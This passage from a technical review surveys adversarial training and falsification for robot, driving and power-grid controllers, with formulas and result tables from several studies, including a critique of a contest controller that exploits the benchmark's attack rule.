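One kind of adversary alters the controller's measurements. The fast gradient sign method, for example, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase a network's error, then shifts every pixel a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot's network classifies a "stop" gesture as "activate" after each colour value changes by at most 2 steps on an 8-bit scale, a difference a person can't see.

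A physical adversary disturbs the machine and leaves its sensors alone, for instance by pulling a robot's foot sideways. Other examples are shoves against walking robots and opponents that cut lines in power-grid competitions.

The third kind of adversary controls other actors or the whole scenario, for example by choosing when the car ahead brakes. In the control-loop equations, a sensor adversary chooses the measurement error $v_k$, while the other two choose parts of the disturbance $w_k$ or the starting state.

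### The worst-case objective and one training cycle

Ordinary training lowers the average cost over the training distribution. Adversarial training lowers the expected cost under the worst adversary $\nu$ in a permitted set $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k, u_k)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each step, such as a penalty for a collision. The formula doesn't include how often the worst case occurs. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 on a dry road and 100 on ice, while policy B has a cost of 5 on a dry road and 20 on ice. If one trip in a thousand is icy, the average cost is about 1.1 for A and 5.0 for B, so ordinary training selects A. The worst-case objective selects B, although B is worse on 999 trips out of 1,000. The objective itself can therefore cause some loss of nominal performance (performance in ordinary conditions).

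Solving this game exactly is usually too expensive, so designers train two networks in turn. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the following cycle, starting from random weights:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run the controller against it in the simulator and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Adjust the controller to raise its reward. Repeat these two steps a set number of times.
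3. Freeze the controller. Run new simulations and adjust the adversary to lower the controller's reward, again for a set number of rounds.
4. Return to the first step with the stronger adversary.

If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to beat its particular habits and nothing else.

### Falsification

An adversary is also useful for testing a controller without training it. Falsification is the search for a run that violates a stated specification. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes each simulated scenario by a list of parameters $w$, such as friction or sensor errors, from a permitted set $\mathbb{W}$. It expresses the specification as a safety margin $\varphi(w)$, for example the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, and counts a negative margin as a failure.

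Each simulation may be slow, so the algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next one. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted margin $m(w)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(w)$. The next setting to simulate is

$$w_n = \arg\min_{w \in \mathbb{W}}\ m_{n-1}(w) - \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(w)$$

where $\beta_n$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose $\sqrt{\beta_n} = 2$. One setting has a predicted margin of 5 metres with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 8 metres with an uncertainty of 5. Their lower bounds are 3 and −2 metres, so the algorithm simulates the second, even though its predicted margin is larger. The result updates the model, and the search continues until it finds a failure, runs out of simulations, or has a positive lower bound everywhere.

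Specifications often combine several conditions. For example, "Fly below 3 metres whenever the battery is below 30%" becomes $\varphi = \max(b - 0.3,\ 3 - h)$, where $b$ is the battery level and $h$ the height. The maximum puts a kink in the function, which a smooth model fits badly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each condition separately and combine the predictions. On a small artificial problem, this approach found the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 attempts, whereas a single model took more than 35 steps and failed in 5 of the 15. For one learned controller, the single-model search did worse than random sampling.

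In the driving example, a car approaches an obstacle 5 metres away at 3 metres per second, and at each of 100 steps the sensor may place the obstacle anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. With 250 simulations each, the guided search found more collisions than random sampling. It also found a more severe worst case, in which the car overshot by 1.4 centimetres on average, compared with 0.7 centimetres for random sampling.

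If the lower bound becomes positive everywhere, Ghosh and colleagues can prove, with a chosen level of confidence, that no failure exists in $\mathbb{W}$. The proof assumes that each condition varies smoothly enough with the parameters. It also covers only the permitted set, so it does not apply to a sensor reading of 5.6 metres.

### Forces on simulated robots

Pinto and colleagues wanted controllers that tolerate modelling errors. Their idea is that these errors often act like extra forces. If a floor has more friction than in the simulator, for example, it pulls backward harder on the robot's feet. A controller that withstands an opponent's forces, chosen to disrupt it, may therefore also cope with the extra friction.

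The experiments used five simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary could act only at places chosen using domain knowledge, such as the hopper's foot, and not on every joint. For each task, 50 controllers were trained from different random starts with standard mass and friction, then tested with both changed. Controllers from ordinary training lost much of their reward when the friction changed, while the adversarially trained ones lost less.

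Training with the adversary did not make the controllers worse in undisturbed conditions. The best walker's reward rose from 5,418 to 5,854, the best running robot's rose from 5,093 to 5,444, and rewards on the other three tasks barely changed. One possible reason is that ordinary training often got stuck on poor policies and the disturbances helped it escape. These results are encouraging, but the robots are simple and planar, and their simulator gives them exact measurements.

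The adversary's strength needs tuning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from completing the task.

### An attacker and a defender

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a similar game to train controllers for cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software), but took the reward from written safety requirements. These requirements are in a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, which gives each run a margin like Ghosh and colleagues' $\varphi$. The defender network learns to raise this margin and the attacker network learns to lower it, with two defender updates for every attacker update.

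In one task, the defender balances a pole on a cart while the attacker varies the track's friction and moves the target the cart must follow. The defender met its requirements from all 1,000 random starting states. A classical robust controller did worse overall and failed in a few cases, although the low control rate of 20 steps per second may have hurt its performance. In another task, the attacker drives the leading car of a convoy, accelerating or braking at up to 5 metres per second squared. The defender, driving the car behind, kept a much larger safety margin than a classical controller.

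A thousand runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3% by the rule of three, but only for the starting states and attacker used in those runs. Pinto and colleagues ran a harder test by freezing the finished controller and training a new adversary against it. Bortolussi and colleagues make no worst-case guarantee and suggest adding a shield. Their defender also had drawbacks in ordinary use. Its commands to the cart switched rapidly back and forth, and when it followed a leader that did not react to it, it kept a safe distance but wasted energy.

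### A lead car that provokes collisions

An adversary that controls another car can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead car to make the car behind run into it, rewarding it more as the time gap between the two cars shrank. They attacked two existing networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, both meant to keep the following car two seconds behind.

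Neither network had collided in an earlier ten-hour simulated test in which the lead car performed hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation network had looked safer, because it never came closer than 23.8 metres, while the other came within 7.8 metres. The adversary reversed this ranking, causing 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the other over 50,000 episodes against each.

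The collisions revealed that the imitation network kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait for the follower to speed up, and then brake hard. Engineers can act on this fault, but the collision counts are not failure rates for normal traffic, since the lead car had learned to cause crashes. They also don't prove that reinforcement learning is safer in general, because there was only one network of each kind and the reinforcement learning network, which was more robust, also had memory and an extra input.

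### Why the adversary needs limits

Kuutti and colleagues kept the lead car's speed within a motorway range and its acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². They criticise an earlier adversary that had no such limits and rammed the tested car from behind at high speed. Hardly any driver could have avoided such a crash, so it reveals little about the controller.

Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. Each can brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared and needs 115 metres to stop. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can, the follower has up to two seconds to react. But if an adversary controls the lead car and ignores friction, braking at 10 metres per second squared, the lead car stops within 45 metres. The follower then has 105 metres to stop but needs 115, so it crashes even if it reacts instantly.

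Respecting the laws of physics isn't enough, however. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that a manoeuvre can be perfectly plausible for the other vehicle and still leave the tested car no way out. Such scenes also harm training. If every action leads to the same crash and the same penalty, the policy can't learn which action is better, and it may become overcautious everywhere. They therefore require every training scenario $s$ to satisfy

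$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', s) \ge \delta$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\delta$ a safety threshold, so at least one possible policy $\pi'$ must be able to handle the scenario.

Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to judge whether a scene is solvable, because nobody can check every possible policy. A network trained to forecast traffic proposes several paths for the adversarial vehicle, and the expert drives through the scene each path creates. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of its route. They then retrain the network to favour paths that create solvable scenes. During training, the driving policy practises more often on scenes that another network predicts it will fail.

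This check can be wrong in two ways. The expert may fail in a scene that a better driver would survive. It may also solve a scene that a driver without foresight could not, because it receives the other vehicles' true future movements and can slow down for a cut-in before there is any sign of it.

*KG-ASG* (2026) proposes using structured knowledge from crash records to direct the adversarial generator towards particular kinds of crash.

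### Training on attacks with an escape

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, addressed the foresight problem by including a reaction time. For each attack, they calculated a path that kept the car on the road and, after a one-second delay, at least 4 metres from the attacker. They rejected 15% of attacks because no such path existed. In the remaining scenes, they used the escape path as the correct answer for training.

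They attacked SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two networks that plan from camera images. Creating realistic video for one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, which is too slow to repeat at every step of a search, so they copied each network's planning part and fed it object positions instead of images. The search adjusts the attacking car's steering and acceleration through a model of how cars move, with penalties for leaving the road or moving unrealistically. They produced video only for the 50 scenes chosen for each planner. These scenes made up about 14% of the training samples, and the rest were ordinary driving.

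The test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator in which another vehicle blocks the road or approaches from the front or side. The table gives collision rates after training on 50 scenes of each kind:

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car's own path altered, with a recovery | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
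| Attacks aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Attacks on a planner's own weaknesses helped it most. For DiffusionDrive, attacks aimed at SparseDrive were no better than human-scripted scenes. Its collision rate was 30.8% with either once Seyam and colleagues gave the scripted scenes the same kind of calculated escape path. Much of the benefit of adversarial search therefore seems to depend on repeating the search for each new planner, though this evidence comes from only two planners and the results varied between training runs.

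In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's original collisions, it had detected the other vehicle. As with PlanT, the main problem was choosing the right action.

Training on attacks doesn't help every network this much. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's collision rates before this training differ so much between the two studies that results can be compared only within each study.

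Training on a larger share of adversarial scenes does not always improve driving. *RiskStage* (2026) varied this share in the training data of three driving networks. In open-loop tests, all three had the fewest collisions on adversarial scenes when trained only on such scenes. In closed-loop tests, they drove best when adversarial scenes made up 25% or 50% of the data.

### Lechner and colleagues' objection

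Lechner and colleagues argue that adversarial training can make a robot perform its task worse, and they tested this on a physical wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns laser scanner readings into motor commands.

They distinguish three patterns of error. A transient error is an isolated wrong output, with correct outputs for all similar inputs. A systematic error, such as a constant pull to one side, affects every input. A conditional error occurs in one region of inputs, such as when the robot drives forward near an obstacle, while performance elsewhere remains acceptable.

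Their theory covers a broader form of adversarial training, in which designers mark out regions of inputs $D_i$ and state the command $z_i$ that the network must give throughout each region:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(a_i, f_\theta(o_i)) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \max_{o \in D_i} L(z_i, f_\theta(o))$$

The first term is the usual error of the network $f_\theta$ on recorded inputs $o_i$ with correct commands $a_i$. The second is the worst error in each marked region, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training continues until the worst error in the regions falls below a threshold. Lechner and colleagues proved that if the network cannot fit all the training data to within this threshold, the expected error outside the regions is then at least as large as inside. With further assumptions, they argue that the added errors lie close to the regions'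 borders. They treat transient and systematic errors as special cases of conditional errors, in which the affected region is a single input or the whole input space, respectively.

The theorem doesn't determine how large these errors are, so the robot trials matter more. For the laser network, the rule was never to drive forward when something is less than 20 centimetres ahead, and training continued until the network provably obeyed it. Stricter versions apply the rule to more sensor readings:

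| Rule enforced in training | Accuracy on held-out data | Test scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring laser rays under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Any single ray under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Any single ray, with a wider range for the other rays | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

With the mildest rule, the robot failed when it had to go around boxes and along a narrow hallway. At the two milder levels, it failed only while driving forward near the border of the forbidden region, which fits the prediction of conditional errors. The gesture network's errors were spread across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient. Over seven scenarios, the network misread 2 gestures after ordinary training, 2 after training against pixel changes of one step, and 18 after training against changes of two steps.

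An adversarial laser reading could also make the ordinarily trained network command "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The rules removed this danger but made the robot much less useful. The trade-off may not always be this bad, since the tests covered only one robot and seven scenarios, but they do show that a designer can't judge it from the robustness score alone.

### Larger networks and other adversaries

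In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods reduce the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. They compared 456 models, including larger networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In the driving task, the networks trained on summer and winter recordings and then steered a simulated car. Most networks trained the ordinary way completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but none could drive safely after strong adversarial training. It also worsened performance in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training recordings.

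Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss still outweighs the gains from the newer methods by an order of magnitude, but their gesture results are more encouraging. The largest vision transformer recognised 85.9% of new images after ordinary training and 88.9% after the strongest adversarial training, which also made it correct on 89.7% of attacked images. A smaller transformer with ordinary training scored highest on new images, at 94.1%, but had almost no resistance to attack. Using a larger network seems to reduce the conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack in image recognition, though this experiment did not test the transformers in closed loop.

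Training against adversaries that control other vehicles appears to harm ordinary driving less. After Seyam and colleagues trained two planners this way, both collided about as often as before on ordinary recorded scenes, and their predicted paths moved at most 6 centimetres further from the human driver's. Mei and colleagues report fewer collisions and better route completion in both normal and adversarial traffic, with up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline method.

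A likely reason is that the two kinds of adversary train the network differently. Training against pixel changes forces it to give the same command for every slightly altered version of an image, which can make it less sensitive to details it needs, such as a distant bend. Training on scenes with a dangerous driver adds new situations with their own correct responses, without changing the correct responses to ordinary scenes.

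These results therefore narrow Lechner and colleagues' objection without refuting it. Seyam and colleagues tested ordinary driving only in open loop, where small errors cannot compound, whereas Lechner and colleagues based their objection on a robot that had to complete its task. A closed-loop test on routine roads before and after adversarial training would address the objection better.

### Conditions outside the permitted set

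If a search really finds the worst adversary in the permitted set, a controller that survives it will also survive every other adversary in the set. The set can cover conditions that nobody listed. Suppose an adversary may push down on a standing robot with up to 5 newtons. An extra half-kilogram load weighs 4.9 newtons, so the robot should cope with it, because the adversary could have applied the same force. A one-kilogram load weighs 9.8 newtons, which is over the limit, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would cope with it.

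A learned adversary may miss the worst case even inside the set it searches. Each of Kuutti and colleagues' adversaries tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, and different training runs found different ways. Seyam and colleagues' copies of the planners predicted only 54% to 57% of the real planners' collisions on recorded scenes. A controller that survives such a search may therefore still fail against a different adversary.

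Performance can change quickly outside the permitted set. In Kuutti and colleagues' tests, the reinforcement-learning network had no collisions in 25,000 episodes with the lead car's speed capped at 30 metres per second, but had 16 in the next 25,000 when they raised the cap to 35. In the narrower of the two speed ranges that reached 35, the adversary needed an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes in a training run to cause its first collision, and a search 10% shorter would have found no collisions.

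Resisting tiny pixel changes did not help Lechner and colleagues' driving networks in autumn light, which falls outside that set of changes. Seyam and colleagues' scenes each contain one hostile vehicle and no hostile pedestrians or cyclists, so good results on them are weak evidence that a controller would respond safely to a child running into the road. The lowest friction coefficient in Kuutti and colleagues' tests was 0.4, and ice is usually more slippery than that, so a network that never crashed in these tests could still fail on an icy road.

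## Power-grid control competitions

In the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, the organisers build the grid, choose the disturbances and set the score. Teams submit controllers, which run on scenarios the teams have not seen. In most adversarial experiments on driving, by contrast, the researchers who train a controller also decide what its adversary may do. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, ran the series from 2019 to 2023, and the European research project AI4REALNET held another contest in 2026.

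### The task

A simulator called Grid2Op models the grid. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller receives measurements from the grid and picks an action. Each scenario sets the demand, wind and sunshine, and lasts from a few days to four weeks.

Each line has a thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating. Its loading is

$$\rho = \frac{|I|}{I_{\max}}$$

where $I$ is the current and $I_{\max}$ the limit. Under the 2026 rules, a line disconnects itself when its loading has stayed above 1 for more than three steps, or at once if its loading exceeds 2. The power it carried then moves to other lines and may overload them too.

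Suppose three similar lines bring 240 megawatts to a city, 80 on each. Two have a limit of 100 and the third a limit of 125. A storm cuts one of the weaker lines, and the other two carry 120 each. The remaining weaker line is 20% over its limit and disconnects after about 15 minutes. The last line then carries all 240 megawatts, nearly twice its limit, and soon disconnects too, leaving the city without power.

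Controllers can reroute power by switching, which means connecting or disconnecting a line or rearranging a substation. A substation typically has two busbars, the conductors that join its lines, generators and consumers, and moving some connections to the second busbar splits the flow. Switching costs almost nothing. Controllers can also change the output of power stations (redispatch), reduce wind and solar output (curtailment), and charge or discharge storage units. In the 2020 contests, a controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as a controller that never acts, 80 for completing the scenario and up to 100 if it also kept costs low.

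Switching is cheap but hard to search. A grid with 36 substations and 59 lines has about $10^{21}$ possible arrangements.

### An opponent that cuts lines

Grid operators traditionally follow the N-1 principle, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power station. Ordinary records contain few such losses, and even fewer during heavy demand. Omnes, Marot and Donnot therefore designed an opponent that causes such losses, for use in a 2020 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, 2020).

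Once a day, at a random moment, the opponent cuts one of ten lines for four hours. It is more likely to pick a line carrying more than its own average load, so the attacks tend to be damaging but are still spread over all ten lines. The organisers chose lines that also undergo planned maintenance, so entrants had already met each of these outages, but with warning. Most attacks are therefore corner cases made up of familiar elements.

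### Operator knowledge in the winning entries

Almost no successful entries relied on a neural network alone. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces three habits back to the first contest in 2019.

Entrants shortened the list of actions. The 14-substation grid in that contest has 405 switching actions, but many are mirror images of others, with the two busbars swapped, and have the same effect. Removing the duplicates leaves 203. On larger grids, teams ran long simulations beforehand and kept only the actions that had relieved an overload.

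They also let the controller act only when some line was close to its limit. One 2019 entry called this a warning flag, and all later entries used some version of it. When every line is well below its limit, doing nothing is usually right, and a controller that acts anyway risks causing trouble.

The third habit was to simulate an action before taking it. A network proposes its few highest-ranked actions, the simulator calculates what each would do to the grid, and the controller takes the best. This helps in rare conditions because the simulator solves the power-flow equations for the present state, whether or not anything like it occurred in training, so the network only has to include one good action among its proposals.

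The winners' mix of methods changed over the years. The 2020 NeurIPS winner learned to propose a set of actions for the simulator to filter, and the 2022 winner searched through sequences of actions. Zetto and colleagues name two winners for 2023, La Javaness and Artelys, companies that both trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) also reports that the company's agent topped that year's leaderboard. Expert systems with no reinforcement learning took several top-three places.

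A short action list has the same weakness as PDM-Closed's fifteen paths, because it may lack the manoeuvre that a rare situation needs. Zetto and colleagues found some evidence of this when their controller did better with all 203 distinct actions than with a list of 82 chosen for safety after the loss of a line.

### Adversarial training in 2020 and 2021

Omnes and colleagues ran four top entries on scenarios with and without the opponent:

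| Entry | Built for a contest with an opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | No | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The entry that had never faced an opponent lost two thirds of its score, while rl_agnet lost a seventh. This fits the idea that practice against attacks helps, but the entries came from different teams using different methods, and only one strong entry came from the contest without attacks. Omnes and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion from these data.

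A further test simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, to measure how well each controller had prepared the grid before anything went wrong. rl_agnet was clearly ahead on this measure. The other two entries from the contest with attacks had much higher scores than the baseline that only reconnects lines, but they prepared the grid no better. They probably relied on repairing the damage after an attack.

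Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, ran the cleaner experiment of training one controller in several ways. They took the winner of another 2020 contest and trained an adversary to black it out by cutting a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. The adversary could choose from about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They then froze the adversary and trained the controller against it, which is simpler than the alternating cycle usually used for the min-max objective. The table shows how many of 864 steps (three days) the controller survived on average:

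| Adversary used in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Attacks on loaded lines | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Prefers loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped against every kind of attack, and the controller also completed every scenario when there were no attacks. Extra training time alone doesn't explain that second result, because controllers trained against random attacks barely improved when there were no attacks. The controller showed no sign of the loss of ordinary performance that Lechner and colleagues found in their robots.

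With the improved controller, the grid still blacked out after about 28 hours of learned attacks. Unlike Pinto and colleagues with their robots, Pan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the improved controller, so its remaining weaknesses may be worse than they appear in the last column.

A good contest score was a poor guide to robustness. In one comparison, the winning controller survived 790 steps without attacks, and the third-placed entry survived 451. Under attacks from an adversary trained on the winner, the winner survived 18 steps and the third-placed entry survived 98. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversary was trained to exploit the winner's weaknesses, but an adversary trained on a different, weak controller also did more damage to the winner than to the third-placed entry.

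### False measurements

These opponents change the grid but leave the measurements correct. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) instead altered the measurements received by an existing controller, trained by reinforcement learning, as it ran on the 14-substation grid, without changing the grid.

The tests used three sources of error. The first imitates ordinary faults. At each step, with a set probability, one measurement drops to zero or is multiplied by a random factor, and the fault lasts half an hour on average. The second is a gradient attack, which changes all the measurements at every step by up to 10% to make the controller's preferred action look worse. Earlier work found that the usual checks on grid data miss changes of that size. The third is an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack.

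Tjhay and colleagues compared the controller's total reward, steps survived and reward per action with their undisturbed levels. With a 20% chance of a new fault at each step, the controller survived about 95% as long as it did undisturbed. In most tests with random faults or the gradient attack, total reward and survival stayed above 90% of their undisturbed levels, although random faults made the controller take many unnecessary actions. The learned adversary reduced all three measures to below 30%.

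The learned adversary changed 53 actions per thousand steps, against 34 for the heaviest random faults, yet it did far more damage, partly because of its timing. Its method was cruder than the gradient attack, since it could only replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number. A control room might well notice such an absurd current reading, so the result probably overstates what a hidden attacker could achieve. It still shows that the controller had serious weaknesses that random testing missed.

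Training against line cuts is unlikely to fix this, because it teaches the controller how to respond when its inputs show which line is broken.

### The 2026 rollout controller

The 2026 contest used a grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators, divided into three regions. Each scenario lasted a week. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in the contest that completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. The controller chooses actions by rollout, not with a trained network. It proposes many actions, simulates each one briefly and takes the best.

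Some proposals come from linear sensitivity factors, which estimate how flows shift without solving the full power-flow equations. If line $e$ carries a flow $f_e$ and goes out of service, the flow on another line $\ell$ becomes approximately

$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e$$

where $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to $\ell$. In the example of the city, the share is one half for each remaining line, which gives $80 + 0.5 \times 80 = 120$ megawatts. The controller uses these factors to find lines that it could open on purpose to relieve an overload elsewhere. It also has a library of 907 substation arrangements that had relieved stress in earlier simulations, and it generates further arrangements near the overloaded lines on the spot.

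A convex program sets redispatch, curtailment and storage. In a convex problem every local optimum is also a global one, so a computer can find the best solution quickly and reliably. Without the terms for planned outages, the program is

$$\min\ 1000\,\|\xi\|^2 + 0.03\,\|\Delta P\|^2 + 50\sum_r c_r + 0.1\,\|s\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |f_\ell + (\Phi\,\Delta i)_\ell| \le 0.95\,\bar f_\ell + \xi_\ell, \qquad \sum_j \Delta i_j = 0$$

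Here $\Delta P$ is the change in generator output, $c_r$ is the curtailment of renewable unit $r$, and $s$ is the storage power. Together they change the power entering the grid at each point by $\Delta i$, which the matrix $\Phi$ of sensitivity factors converts into changes in flow. The limit on line $\ell$ is $\bar f_\ell$, and $\xi_\ell$ is how far the flow remains above 95% of that limit. Further constraints limit how fast each generator can change its output. To reflect an operator's priorities, the weights penalize overloads by far the most, and curtailment much more than redispatch.

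The controller then simulates each candidate for two steps, or ten minutes, using the full power-flow equations and assuming that it does nothing further. It scores each simulated state by

$$\Psi = -\sum_\ell [1-\rho_\ell]_+^2 + 200\sum_\ell m_\ell\,[\rho_\ell-1]_+^2$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $m_\ell$ rises from 1 to 4 as a line gets closer to disconnecting. Even with $m_\ell = 1$, one line at 110% of its limit costs as much as fifty lines at 80% earn. The worse of the two simulated states counts, plus small charges for curtailment and redispatch. The controller takes the candidate with the lowest total and adds the best actions from other regions if they lower it further.

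The controller usually doesn't run this search. While every line is loaded below 90%, it only makes minor adjustments, such as restoring curtailed wind power. The full search starts when a line is forecast to reach 130%. The controller also has two longer checks, one that looks eight steps ahead when an overload persists and one that prepares the grid for announced outages due within the next hour.

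The simulation resembles a predictive safety filter but provides much weaker guarantees. It ignores surprise outages, and a grid that survives ten minutes may be unable to survive the next ten. Decisions had a five-minute limit, but 99% took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

### Removing one part at a time

Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off individual parts and repeated the same 764 practice scenarios:

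| Controller | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 706 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an older dispatch program published by RTE | 631 |
| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without the new convex program | 682 |
| Without the eight-step check | 688 |
| Without preparation for announced outages | 689 |
| Without arrangements generated on the spot | 689 |
| Without line openings found by sensitivity factors | 702 |
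| Doing nothing | 152 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |

The line openings, the most direct use of the sensitivity factors, made no detectable difference. OptimCVXPY mattered most, but by itself it did worse than doing nothing, mainly because it specified generator changes that were not achievable. The full controller applies OptimCVXPY's proposals only after checking them in simulation. The difference in performance is good evidence for simulating first, although the full controller also has switching actions that OptimCVXPY lacks.

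The controller still depends on data. Its designers used training scenarios to set the library and several thresholds, and they tested 14 variants on the contest's validation scenarios. The final 208 scenarios were separate, so they give the fairer result. The controller completed 189 of them, compared with 184 of the validation scenarios, but its score was lower (64.4 compared with 72.9). Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not identified why.

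They also tried to add learning. A neural network that proposed extra actions did not measurably improve results, a learned ranking of actions at best matched the hand-designed one, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. Models trained to predict which actions would lead to survival several hours later did only slightly better than guessing. Other neural networks might do better.

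The controller ranked among the top five on the validation leaderboard, and only one of the other four had a better ratio of score to computing time. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not give the final ranking or describe the other leading entries, so their result doesn't show whether a learned controller did better in the same contest.

### The share that came from the attack rule

The 2026 result in the table may partly reflect a rule that let the controller prevent most attacks. The opponent could attack 22 lines, with attacks in each region nominally 32 hours apart, but an attack was cancelled if any attackable line in that region was already out of service. The controller therefore deliberately kept one such line per region disconnected whenever loadings allowed. It faced 62 attacks over all 764 practice runs, compared with 2,378 without the deliberate disconnections. Without them, it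 also completed 27 fewer scenarios, a drop from 92.4% to 88.9%. If the same share applied to the final test, the tactic would account for about 7 of the 208 scenarios.

That is probably an underestimate. When the researchers switched off the deliberate openings, they left on a related rule that also blocks attacks. Under this rule, the controller does not reconnect an attackable line if it is the only one out of service in its region. The nominal schedule implies about 16 attacks per week across the three regions, but the controller without deliberate openings faced only about 3 per run. Some of the shortfall has other causes, such as planned outages and limits on the opponent's budget. Still, a baseline that always reconnects lines faced 3,513 attacks, even though most of its runs ended early. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not report a test with both rules off, which would be needed to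 show the full effect.

The trick's effect on what the contest measured matters more than its effect on the score. The complete controller faced only 62 attacks in 764 weeks, so it was rarely tested on the condition the opponent was meant to create. The version without deliberate openings gives better evidence of how the controller handles attacks, and it completed 89% of its runs with several attacks in a typical week. On a real grid the trick would be harmful, because a storm can still hit a region where a line is already out, and the missing line makes the next failure harder to withstand. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the benefit depends on the benchmark's rule, and they propose adversaries that can adapt.

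### Learned controllers with search or physics

In 2026, Zetto and colleagues kept a learned policy but supplemented it with search. They adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When a line exceeds 98% of its limit, their program simulates sequences of switching actions, running up to 250 simulations per decision. The network then learns from the action that kept the simulated grid running longest.

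On the 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues' best version survived an average of 98.4% of the four weeks, compared with 91.8% for a strong reinforcement-learning controller without tree search and 10.5% for doing nothing. These percentages measure time survived, so they can't be compared with the share of scenarios completed in the 2026 contest. The figures for the trained controllers average each run's best result during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. The paper describes no opponent in this test.

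Their comparisons of design choices are more informative. A reward of one point for every step without a blackout worked better than rewards that also counted costs and safety margins. Measurements of line loadings alone were enough, and adding the other measurements slowed learning. Search without guidance from a neural network reached about the same survival as guided search and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that good grid control may depend more on search and physical rules of thumb than on the learned policy. The failed learning experiments of Krame Kadurha and colleagues also suggest this.

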